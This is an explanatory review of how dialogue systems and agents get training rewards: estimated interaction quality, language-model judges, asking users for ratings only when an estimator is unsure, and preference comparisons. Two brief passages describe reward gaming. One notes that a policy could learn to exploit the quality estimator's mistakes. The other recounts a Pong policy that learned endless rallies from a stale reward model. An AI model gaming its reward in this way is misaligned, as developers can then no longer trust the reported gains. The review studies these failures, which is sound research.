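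The recordings were 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus information line whose callers really wanted to catch a bus. The estimator sees no belief state and nothing about the subject of the call. Its inputs describe the course of the conversation, such as whether the speech recogniser understood the caller, how confident it was, and whether the system had to repeat a question. The reward is

reward = 5 × (quality − 1) − number of turns

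so a top rating is worth 20 points, as success is in the usual formula, and a middling rating of 3 is worth 10.

*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) replaced the original estimator with a *BiLSTM*, a recurrent network that reads the exchanges so far forwards and backwards. An attention mechanism then gives more weight to the exchanges that matter most. The network learns how earlier events affect quality, whereas the original estimator relied on hand-made summaries, such as the number of repeated questions in the last three exchanges.

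Ultes also found a flaw in earlier tests of these estimators. Each exchange had its own label but shared its history with others in the same call, and exchanges from one call could appear in both the training and test data. In those tests, the BiLSTM with attention scored 0.75, above the 0.69 that human raters reach. The score is the share of exchanges rated exactly right, averaged over the five ratings. When Ultes kept each call entirely in one set or the other, the BiLSTM's score fell to 0.54, and the original estimator's fell from 0.55 to 0.44.

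The new estimator was within one point of the experts' label 94 per cent of the time. A one-point error changes the reward by 5 points, the same amount as five extra turns, though Ultes regards such an error as unimportant for the reward.

Ultes tested the estimator outside bus timetables by training policies to help users find five things: Cambridge restaurants, Cambridge hotels, San Francisco restaurants, San Francisco hotels and laptops. Each policy trained on 1,000 dialogues with a simulated user. The table gives averages over the five subjects.

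| Errors in the user's input | Reward used in training | Task success | Estimated quality | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Task success | 98% | 3.31 | 5.8 |
| 0% | Estimated quality | 98% | 3.48 | 5.5 |
| 15% | Task success | 92% | 3.02 | 7.1 |
| 15% | Estimated quality | 91% | 3.20 | 6.5 |
| 30% | Task success | 83% | 2.78 | 8.2 |
| 30% | Estimated quality | 82% | 2.97 | 7.7 |

On average, policies trained without any information about the task completed almost as many tasks as those trained on success, but the gap was wider in some cases. For San Francisco restaurants at the 15 per cent error rate, training without task information lowered the success rate from 90 to 84 per cent. In the 2017 experiments, which used the original estimator, it lowered the success rate for Cambridge hotels from 79 to 66 per cent at the same error rate. Ultes and colleagues suggest that when the system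 often mishears, even successful calls are frustrating, so quality ratings differ less between successful and failed calls.

The gains in quality are weaker evidence because the estimator that measured them also supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to exploit the estimator's mistakes would show the same improvement. In a more independent check from the 2017 work, paid callers in Cambridge's restaurant trials rated their own satisfaction. Training on estimated quality gave about the same success rate as training on filtered success reports, with slightly higher satisfaction. Training directly on the callers' ratings raised satisfaction slightly further.

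In one call from those trials, the caller asked at the start for expensive European food, but the system, which was trained on success, still asked three times whether they wanted somewhere cheap, moderate or expensive. It eventually found a suitable café. The success reward for this seven-turn call is 13, but the estimator rated its quality 1, so the quality reward would be −7. Systems trained on quality repeated themselves less.

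Quality ratings take a lot of work to collect. Ultes and colleagues point out that 200 labelled calls were enough, while a success predictor typically needs 1,000, but three experts rated each of the 4,885 turns in those 200 calls. The method also detects failure only to the extent that it disrupts the conversation. If a system confidently offers the wrong restaurant and the caller doesn't notice, the record looks smooth, as it does for the Cote call.

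### Language models as judges

The earlier estimators needed labelled conversations and a limited set of topics. A language model can judge a conversation about almost anything from written instructions alone. A typical prompt, in *AJ-Bench* (2026), contains the user's instruction, a record of what the agent did, and directions to look for errors, explain the reasoning and finish with a verdict of true or false. Developers use these verdicts to compare agents and, increasingly, as rewards in training.

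Several benchmarks published in 2026 report how often these judges agree with people who examined the same records. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 agents' attempts at tasks on Android phones. Smaller checks appear in *iOSWorld* (2026), *EVIDENT* (2026), *PAUSE* (2026) and *iPrefBench* (2026), which all test agents that operate apps or services for a user.

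| Source | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the task | 76–91%, depending on model and method |
| *PAUSE* | Whether the agent achieved the task's targets | 77–86% for two smaller models |
| *EVIDENT* | Which of four outcomes occurred | 88–92% |
| *iOSWorld* | Whether the agent completed the task | 89% |
| *iPrefBench* | Whether the agent met listed criteria, including personal preferences | 97% |

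In the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, pairs of human annotators gave the same verdict 88.4 per cent of the time before discussing their differences. The best judges agreed with the final labels about as often. Successes and failures were nearly equal in number, so accuracies of 76 to 91 per cent correspond to values of *J* from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Even the weakest judge had a higher *J* than the Cambridge callers did during learning in 2011, but the comparison favours the judges because they could see the task.

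Elaborate methods didn't consistently help. A simple judge that looked at 48 screenshots sampled from each attempt matched or beat most purpose-built ones. With only the last screenshot, its accuracy fell by 2.4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model, because the end of an attempt doesn't always show whether it succeeded. When Wang, Gu and colleagues used some of these judges as rewards, the more accurate ones produced better agents.

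They also found that two judging models differed in their most persistent errors. One mostly rejected successful attempts, and the other mostly accepted failed ones. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these errors, but accepting failed attempts is usually more dangerous for training, as the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest.

### Judging without the user's goal

The high agreement in these benchmarks depends on an explicit task. *iPrefBench* is the clearest case, because its criteria spell out the simulated user's preferences. The judge and the human annotators mark each attempt against the same list, so agreement of 97 per cent means that they read the record in the same way, not that either could have worked out the preferences without the list. A judge given extra information may also not use it. *PAUSE* gave its judges a summary of a correct attempt, but GPT-5-mini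 tended to rely on the agent's own record instead, and it agreed with people less often than the stronger models did.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested judges with less information. Their agents handled simulated customers of shops and airlines, and the result of each conversation could be checked, mostly against a database. Three outside annotators rated how satisfying 150 of the conversations were. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5 per cent had failed, almost exactly the 57.3 per cent failure rate of the whole sample, so their ratings were not useful for predicting success. Among conversations from a set of deliberately damaged agents, the one with the highest human rating broke off in the middle of a task.

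Language models gave satisfaction ratings much like the annotators'. A developer who checked a model used as a judge against human satisfaction ratings would conclude that it worked well, although neither the model's ratings nor the humans' distinguished success from failure. Bodhwani and colleagues then compared two kinds of judge on about 3,700 conversations. One rated how the conversation would feel to a customer, without seeing the task or the agent's actions in the database. Given one successful and one failed conversation, it scored the successful one higher only 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The other judge saw the goal and the actions, and assessed whether the agent had followed the company's policies and resolved the request. It scored the successful conversation higher 73 per cent of the time.

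Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each judge could see. But the judges also answered different questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the evidence. It also doesn't show that real customers are as poor at judging their own success, because the annotators weren't the customers. The callers in Cambridge, who at least knew their tasks, did better than chance.

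The better-informed judge was also much more reliable for large differences than for small ones. It ranked 25 agent configurations in nearly the same order as the database checks, but among pairs with almost equal success rates, it ranked the worse agent higher 31 per cent of the time. Developers who use a judge to decide whether a small change has helped are usually comparing agents with similarly close success rates.

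In spoken conversations, the system may also mishear the user. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared scores from humans and LLM judges for calls to a telecoms service. On whether the system still achieved the caller's goal after mishearing something, the human scores were only 12 to 27 per cent as high as the LLM judges' scores. A success predictor most needs to be right about these calls, because the system's record of what the caller wanted may itself be wrong.

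Agreement is lower again when the question is how the user felt. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and language models chose which of two conversations the user would find more satisfying, or called them equal. The models agreed with people in 59.0 per cent of ratings, while pairs of people agreed with each other in only 47.4 per cent. None of these people were the users themselves, so a model could match the typical outsider's guess and still be wrong about the user.

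In *Substance over Style* (2025), people talked to a coaching chatbot and answered 19 questions about the conversation. Three experts and a language model answered the same questions from the transcript. Experts and users agreed with each other more than either agreed with the model. Agreement was highest on fairly objective questions about the goals users had set, and lowest on questions about users' personal impressions. The experts also had only the transcript, so part of the model's shortfall came from how it interpreted the conversation, not from missing information. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

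Interpreting the record better can't reveal a goal that the record doesn't contain. A language model does have one advantage over the Cambridge network, because it can use information about what people usually want. For example, it might assign a lower probability of success to the call in which the user chose Cote, because the user never asked where the restaurant was. But some callers already know the address. If 70 per cent of the people who have exactly this conversation get everything they need, any yes-or-no prediction will be wrong for at least 30 per cent, because their transcripts are identical.

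The judge could give a probability of 0.7 instead, which would be correct on average. This would also reward a policy for offering the address, if the judge gave a higher probability to calls in which the system offered it. But the judge can't tell from the transcripts alone whether the right figure is 0.7 or 0.4, so someone has to ask at least some of the callers.

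## Training the estimator on live users and asking only when it is unsure

The Cambridge group's first success predictor learned from a simulated user, which takes a lot of work to build and only roughly resembles real callers. In 2016, Su and colleagues replaced it with an estimator that learns from live callers' ratings while it helps to train the policy. The estimator starts with no rated calls, and the policy starts from scratch. To bother callers less, the system uses *active querying*, asking for a rating only when the estimator is unsure whether the call succeeded.

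### What happens after each call

1. When the conversation ends, a neural network converts the record of the call into a list of 64 numbers.
2. The estimator compares this list with those of earlier rated calls. It gives a probability that the caller would report success, which stays close to one half if it has seen few similar calls.
3. If the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks the caller for a rating. The answer decides whether the call earns the 20 points for success, and the call joins the estimator's examples. Outside that range, the estimator's own verdict decides.
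4. The system subtracts a point for each turn, updates the policy with the resulting reward, and takes the next call.

Much research on active querying assumes that a program can pick the most informative examples from an unrated pool. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Su (2018) explains why this doesn't suit a telephone dialogue system. The system would have to ask the current caller to rate someone else's call without knowing what that person wanted. So before each caller hangs up, it has to decide whether to ask them for a rating.

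### Describing a call with 64 numbers

The estimator needs an input of fixed length, but some calls last three turns and others thirty. A *dialogue embedding* therefore represents every call as a list of 64 numbers. For each turn, the program records the 74 subject-independent features that the group also used in its later off-line predictor. One recurrent network processes the turns forwards and another processes them backwards, and each produces 32 numbers per turn. Averaging each network's outputs over the turns and joining the two results gives the 64 numbers for the call.

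To train these networks, the researchers added a third that reconstructs the features of every turn from the 64 numbers alone. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original features. This requires recorded calls but no ratings, and the researchers had 8,565 such calls from earlier trials with paid callers. A new service would have to collect similar recordings before it could use the method.

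An embedding trained this way keeps information that helps reconstruct the turns, which may not be the information that separates success from failure. When the researchers plotted the embeddings of 650 other calls, the clearest pattern was call length. Failed calls of more than 15 turns lay close together, but many shorter failures were scattered among the successes, which would make them hard for an estimator to identify.

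In the 2018 version of the work, Su and colleagues also tried an embedding trained to predict success on 1,000 simulated calls. Policies learned slightly faster with it at first, but after 300 live calls the two embeddings performed about equally well. The researchers kept the one that didn't need labels.

### How the estimator measures its uncertainty

The estimator is a *Gaussian process*, the kind of model that predicted returns in the 2011 trial. Here it gives each call a hidden score, where a higher score means that the caller is more likely to report success. It assumes that calls with similar embeddings have similar scores. A formula called the *kernel* sets how strongly the scores of two calls, *d* and *d*′, are related:

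k(*d*, *d*′) = *a*² exp(−‖*d* − *d*′‖² / 2*l*²) + σₙ²

The distance between the two embeddings is ‖*d* − *d*′‖. The constant *a* sets how widely scores vary, and *l* sets how far apart two calls can be before a rating of one is little help in predicting a rating of the other. The last term, σₙ², allows for noise in the ratings, so two almost identical calls can receive opposite ratings without forcing the score to swing sharply between them. Su and colleagues call this term white noise, which is normally added only when a call is compared with itself, although their printed formula omits this condition. The program chooses *a*, *l* and σₙ to fit the ratings collected so far.

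For a new call, the Gaussian process gives a mean score, μ, and a variance, σ², which is small if many similar calls have ratings and large if few do. The probability of success is

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half and large positive numbers approaching 1. A larger variance makes the fraction smaller and so pulls the probability towards one half.

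Suppose a call has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 1. The fraction is 2/√2, or about 1.41, and the probability is about 0.92, so the system doesn't ask. If the mean is still 2 but the variance is 9, the fraction falls to 2/√10, or about 0.63, and the probability to about 0.74, so the system asks. When a call is unlike any the estimator has seen, its mean score is near zero and its probability is near one half, so the system always asks.

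A probability near one half can also mean that many callers have rated similar calls and disagreed. For example, a mean of 0.2 and a variance of only 0.1 give a probability of 0.58. The system asks for a rating of this call too, although one more rating will improve the estimator very little.

### Setting the threshold

The limits of 0.15 and 0.85 come from a threshold, λ. The system asks the user when the probability lies between 1 − λ and λ. Su and colleagues started λ at 1, so that every call led to a question, then lowered it to 0.85 over the first 50 calls and left it there. This gave the estimator some examples before the system began to rely on it. Su had compared thresholds of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 with a simulated user. All four greatly reduced the number of questions, and 0.85 gave the best learning but led to slightly more questions than the others.

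A fixed threshold behaves differently as the policy improves. Once callers report success nine times out of ten, an estimator that had learned only this average would give every call a 0.9 probability of success, and the system would never ask for feedback. The system may therefore ask few questions because callers nearly always approve, even if the estimator can't identify the calls they reject.

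### Results with paid callers

The researchers compared four ways of computing the reward. They trained three policies with each method, using callers from Mechanical Turk, and continued training with two of the methods to 850 calls per policy. The table gives the share of calls that callers reported as successes, with standard errors in brackets.

| Source of the reward | Ratings used | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
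|---|---|---|---|
| Calls where Obj and Subj agree | Every call | 85.0% (± 2.1) | – |
| Off-line predictor | None | 89.0% (± 1.8) | – |
| Callers' ratings | Every call | 90.7% (± 1.7) | 87.1% (± 1.0) |
| Estimator with active querying | About 150 per policy | 91.7% (± 1.6) | 90.9% (± 0.9) |

The estimator triggered 454 rating requests in 2,550 calls, or 18 per cent. Between calls 400 and 500, it did about as well as the off-line predictor and training on every rating, with no statistically significant differences between the three. Between calls 500 and 850, it outperformed training on every rating by 3.8 points, a difference significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-tailed *t*-test.

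That test probably overstates the evidence. The standard errors are what you get by treating all 1,050 calls per method as independent, but the calls came from only three policies. If one of the three learned badly, it would lower the success rate of 350 calls. The lead also opened up mainly because the success rate of the policies trained on every rating fell from 90.7 to 87.1 per cent, and a fall of that size could be chance. Su and colleagues describe both learning curves as broadly flat. The results are stronger evidence that the method saves ratings than that it improves the policy.

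Callers still rated every call, and the system ignored the ratings it hadn't requested. The trial therefore measured how few ratings the training needs, but it couldn't measure whether rare questions annoy people less or get more careful answers.

### Failures the estimator missed

Because callers had rated every call, the researchers could check the estimator's verdicts on the 2,096 calls where it didn't ask.

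| Caller's report | Calls | Share where the estimator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,892 | Almost 100% |
| Failure | 204 | 52% |

About 98 calls that callers considered failures therefore received the 20 points for success. The estimator was 95 per cent accurate, but marking every call a success would have been 90 per cent accurate. Measured against callers' reports, its false-positive rate was 48 per cent and its false-negative rate was close to zero, so Youden's index (*J*) was about 0.52.

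The missed failures don't show that the estimator was overconfident. It had given each of them a probability of success above 0.85, and callers rated only about 5 per cent of all calls above that threshold as failures. The threshold allows up to 15 per cent. When failures are rare, a small share of errors among predicted successes can include a large share of all failures. Su and colleagues attribute the low figure to this imbalance between successes and failures, and judge the overall performance adequate.

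These figures compare the estimator with what callers reported, not with what the system supplied. During learning in 2011, callers reported failure in only 43 per cent of incomplete calls. If the callers here were similar, and the estimator caught about half of the failures they reported, only about 22 per cent of incomplete calls would have received the reward for a failure. This is a rough estimate because it combines two trials with different systems. Su and colleagues also computed objective ratings but compared these policies only by callers' reports, so their results wouldn't reveal a bias towards "success" that callers and the estimator shared.

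The estimator would probably place the Cote call among many similar calls that callers had approved, so the system wouldn't ask the caller. If it did ask, the caller would give the same mistaken "yes".

### Whether the noise term explains the gain

Su and colleagues write that their system did better than one trained on raw ratings "presumably" because its noise model reduces the effect of inconsistent feedback. In the conclusion of the 2018 version, they state that the method successfully filters inaccurate responses. The experiments support only the more cautious wording, because the researchers didn't train a version without the noise term.

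The estimator could reduce random errors even without the noise term. If callers approved nearly all of the calls similar to a new one, the system gives the new call 20 points, and a caller who presses the wrong key has no effect on the reward. This would remove many of the wrong rejections, which affected 6 per cent of complete calls in 2011. It wouldn't remove wrong approvals where most callers make the same mistake, because the estimator learns the most common answer. Testing one version that asked every caller and another without the noise term would have helped separate these effects.

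Su tested the choice of questions separately, using a simulated user who gave the wrong rating 35 per cent of the time. One system asked for a rating when the estimator was unsure, and the other asked after every second call. The system that asked when the estimator was unsure kept improving to a success rate of about 93 per cent, while the other levelled off at a lower rate. Su concludes that the measure of uncertainty helped the system find useful ratings.

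The comparison doesn't include how many questions the first system asked. If 35 per cent of answers are wrong, an estimator that predicts answers accurately can never be more than 65 per cent sure what a user will answer. Unless the noise term removed most of that uncertainty, the first system would have asked after nearly every call, and its advantage could have come from having more ratings.

### When an answer is worth asking for

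The benefit of asking depends on how often callers answer wrongly. Suppose an estimator gave the true probability that a call was complete, and callers erred at the 2011 rates, approving 57 per cent of incomplete calls and rejecting 6 per cent of complete ones. The table shows how often the verdict would be wrong if the system relied on the estimator, and how often if it asked the caller and accepted the answer.

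| Probability that the call is complete | Wrong without asking | Wrong after asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 32% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 21% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 9% |

Asking improves the verdict only when the probability that the call succeeded is between about 0.38 and 0.88. It does the most harm when the call has probably failed, because the caller is quite likely to approve the call anyway. The range Su and colleagues used, 0.15 to 0.85, would start too low for callers like these.

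The calculation leaves out that each answer also helps train the estimator for later calls, which is a good reason to ask more often early in training. It also assumes that the answer replaces the estimate, as it does in the Cambridge system. A system that knew the error rates could combine the answer with the estimate. If a call had a 0.15 chance of being complete, a "yes" would raise the chance only to 0.23, and the system would still classify the call as a failure. The Cambridge estimator couldn't do this, because it predicts what callers will report and doesn't separately estimate whether the task was complete.

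### Assistants that ask what the user wants

A system can also ask about the goal before it finishes the task. Asking the caller who chose Cote whether they needed the address might have prevented the failure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that weighs the likely benefit of a clarifying question against the burden on the user. The assistant keeps several guesses about what the user wants, each with a weight. If the most likely guess has a weight of 0.6, the assistant estimates a 40 per cent chance that the user will have to correct its answer. If it gives a wrong guess a high weight, it will estimate a low chance of correction and have little reason to ask. Similarly, the Cambridge system didn't ask about the failures it had scored above 0.85.

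In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost by limiting questions. They tested eight language models on customer-service tasks in four domains, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. They counted one unit of *user attention* for each question, plus up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself or didn't need it. A language model judged these additions. To check the measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they judged one conversation more tiring, it was the one with the higher total 75 per cent of the time.

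With no limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation and earned an average reward of 49.4 out of 100.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

These limits preserved 86 to 94 per cent of the total reward, but that percentage makes them look better than they were, because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. The last column better shows what users gave up. A user who wouldn't give up two points of reward to save a unit of attention would do better with an agent that could ask freely.

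Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16 per cent. Asking only when the estimated benefit of a question exceeded a threshold didn't reduce the cost at all. So a sound rule for when to ask can still fail if a model estimates the benefits badly. Reviewing each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by a further 13 per cent under the same limits, with little loss of reward.

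The models also differed in how well they asked questions. On telecoms tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In the shopping tasks, each user had about seven unstated requirements, and agents discovered only 31 per cent of them even with no limit. For those users, the questions agents failed to ask mattered more than the unnecessary ones. The simulated users never forgot what they wanted, so real users may be less helpful.

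### Paying for correct answers in language-model training

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the Cambridge set-up, because a model mostly grades itself and occasionally gets outside help. The training program looked up the correct answer to 20 per cent of the mathematics problems. For the rest, it rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

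| Problems with correct answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, where the model's answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Requesting correct answers for the problems on which the model was least consistent worked no better than requesting them for random problems, and neither method reliably improved on requesting none. The remaining self-graded problems contained so many wrong answers that the model learned its own mistakes and training eventually collapsed. Both methods did better when the program discarded the self-graded problems and trained the model only on the correct answers it had requested.

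CARE, the researchers' own method, first predicts which of the model's common answers are right and trains on those. For the remaining problems, it requests the answers it expects to change the training update most and discards the rest. The Cambridge system never discarded a call, but either asked the caller or relied on the estimator. The estimator supplied the reward for 82 per cent of calls, including the 98 or so that callers had reported as failures. The system didn't collapse within 850 calls, perhaps because the estimator had learned from people's ratings instead of from the policy's most common behaviour.

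Wang and colleagues could also rely on every answer they received, but a system that annoys a user by asking for a rating may still get a wrong one.

### Choosing which comparisons to show people

Most recent work on active querying concerns preference models, which learn from people's choices between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical methods, describes choosing both which comparisons to request and which people to ask. Choosing the most reliable people can help a developer learn what people in general prefer, but when only the user knows the goal, nobody else can answer in the user's place.

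In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a preference model and a language model together, as the Cambridge group had trained its estimator and policy. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The preference model contains 100 small networks, and each predicts which response in a pair a person would choose. A person then chooses between the two responses for which these predictions vary most.

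This measure distinguishes two situations that the Cambridge rule treats alike. If all 100 networks predict that people would split evenly between two responses, the program looks for a different pair. If half strongly predict one response and half the other, a choice could supply information the model lacks. In one example, the program passed over the near-identical answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and selected a pair in which one answer called a text positive and the other called it neutral.

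With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Part of the tenfold saving came from updating both models continuously, which helped even when the program picked pairs at random. By extrapolating from their curves, the researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million choices. Another model simulated all the choices and scored the results. Every training prompt still leads to a question, so the method doesn't reduce interruptions per prompt.

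Asking about the most uncertain pairs doesn't always help. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 language models and compared ways of choosing which pairs to show a language-model judge. It used the judge's choices to train a preference model and to fine-tune a language model directly. The table shows the improvement in average test scores.

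| Pairs chosen | Fine-tuned language model | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| For greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| For greatest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing uncertain pairs may have helped the preference model slightly, though the researchers consider differences below 0.02 on that test too small to count. The fine-tuned model was clearly worse when trained on uncertain pairs than on random ones. Of the three methods, choosing pairs likely to differ greatly in quality worked best for both models, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing responses of clearly different quality gives a less noisy signal than comparing similar ones. A question that gives an estimator new information can therefore be a poor one for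 training the policy.

Mistakes in people's answers could remove the advantage of choosing which questions to ask. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports tests on 12 simulated control tasks, in which a program answered the questions and always preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward. The proposed method learned at least as efficiently as its rivals on most tasks when it chose its own questions. The researchers then repeated the training with choices made by real people through a crowdsourcing service. None of the methods learned these preferences well, and none did better by choosing its questions than by taking them at random.

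## Comparing outcomes instead of rating them

Preference models learn from choices, so someone who reads two replies to the same question only has to pick the better one, without deciding whether either succeeded. This avoids the leniency of callers who approve almost any system that behaves sensibly. But a choice between two outcomes doesn't show whether either met the user's goal.

### Turning choices into a reward

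The standard method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each outcome a reward, *r*, and predicts choices from the difference between two rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent, then A's reward must be 1 higher than B's, and B's 2 higher than C's. A therefore leads C by 3, so the model predicts that people would choose A over C 95 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

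In modern preference models, a neural network computes the reward from the text or video, so it can score outcomes that no one has compared. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability. If the network predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person picks A, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B.

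Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices exactly as well as rewards of 103, 102 and 100. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the choices determine the rewards only up to an added constant.

### Learning from short video clips

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that this approach could train deep neural networks on complex tasks with a few hours of human effort. While a policy acted and learned from a reward network's predictions, a program selected pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour for people to compare, and the reward network trained on all the choices so far.

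Each clip lasted one or two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Usually slightly less effective than error-free comparisons |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but failed to pass the first level of Qbert |
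| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

The backflip best illustrates why the method is useful, because nobody had a reward function for it. For the robotics tasks and games, the researchers could check the policy against a true reward they had hidden from it. They ran each of these tasks only once with human choices, so small differences between tasks mean little.

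Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability plus 0.05, so it stays between 5 and 95 per cent. Without this assumption, the formula gives mistakes on obvious pairs almost no probability. If one clip's reward is 10 higher, the chance of someone choosing the other is about 1 in 22,000, and a single careless click produces a loss of 10. With the assumption, the loss can't exceed about 3, so the click distorts the rewards much less.

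The researchers trained three reward networks on different random samples of the choices and used their disagreement to select questions, much as Asghari and colleagues later did with 100 networks. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random, an early sign of the problems with active querying.

In one of two more informative tests, the reward network learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The network hadn't learned from the early clips how to value the situations that the policy later reached.

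The other test replaced comparisons with exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither was consistently better on Atari. A program supplied both kinds of feedback without errors, so this result doesn't measure human reliability. The researchers think the robotics scores were harder to predict because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, they had removed most of that variation by reducing each reward to little more than its sign.

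### Whether people compare better than they rate

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because they found that people gave comparisons more consistently. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, had already tested this on Mechanical Turk. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned each of 100 people either to score items or to compare pairs. They then converted the scores into choices by picking the higher-scored item in each pair. Five of the tasks had known answers.

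| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

People made fewer mistakes and finished sooner when they compared outcomes than when they rated them. Part of the time saved came from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

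However, each score carries more information than a choice. Shah and colleagues combined five people's answers to estimate the actual quantities. For distances, using comparisons instead of scores cut the squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced errors only modestly, scores did very slightly better.

Comparisons also seem more consistent than ratings on matters of taste. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when derived from comparisons and 0.697 when derived from ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models used as judges. Two models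 agreed on the better of two responses 88 per cent of the time when they compared the responses directly, and 75 per cent when they scored each response separately.

Some evidence favors ratings. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues trained simulated robots on ratings of single clips. People found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. With error-free simulated feedback, ratings could also train better policies than comparisons did, but only with a suitable number of rating levels. Five or six levels worked well for one robot, and two or three for another.

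The two methods may also measure partly different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases where people's ratings of two responses conflicted with their choices between them. People who chose between responses pointed to differences, such as one sounding "a bit unnatural", while those who rated them mostly explained why each was good. Comparisons might therefore be more consistent partly because they draw attention to differences that are easy to see. That kind of agreement is weak evidence of whether a response met the user's goal.

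### What a choice leaves out

White and colleagues point out that someone choosing between two bad outcomes can't report that both are bad. If a caller compared two calls that both found the wrong restaurant, the more polite call would get the higher reward. This doesn't necessarily harm training, which depends only on differences in reward. But a developer can't learn from choices alone how many callers got what they needed.

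Ratings can supply the missing reference point. Zhao and colleagues fixed the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used comparisons to order the rest. Two ways of converting comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 on a five-point scale without these fixed points and 0.16 with them. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) finds that, in some settings, splitting a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons gives more accurate scores than spending it all on either.

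Choices also reveal little about how much better one outcome is. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would give both improvements similar rewards. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this example and prove that no training method based only on choices can always find the model people would most prefer. A method has to trade improvements on some prompts against losses on others, and choices don't show which matter more.

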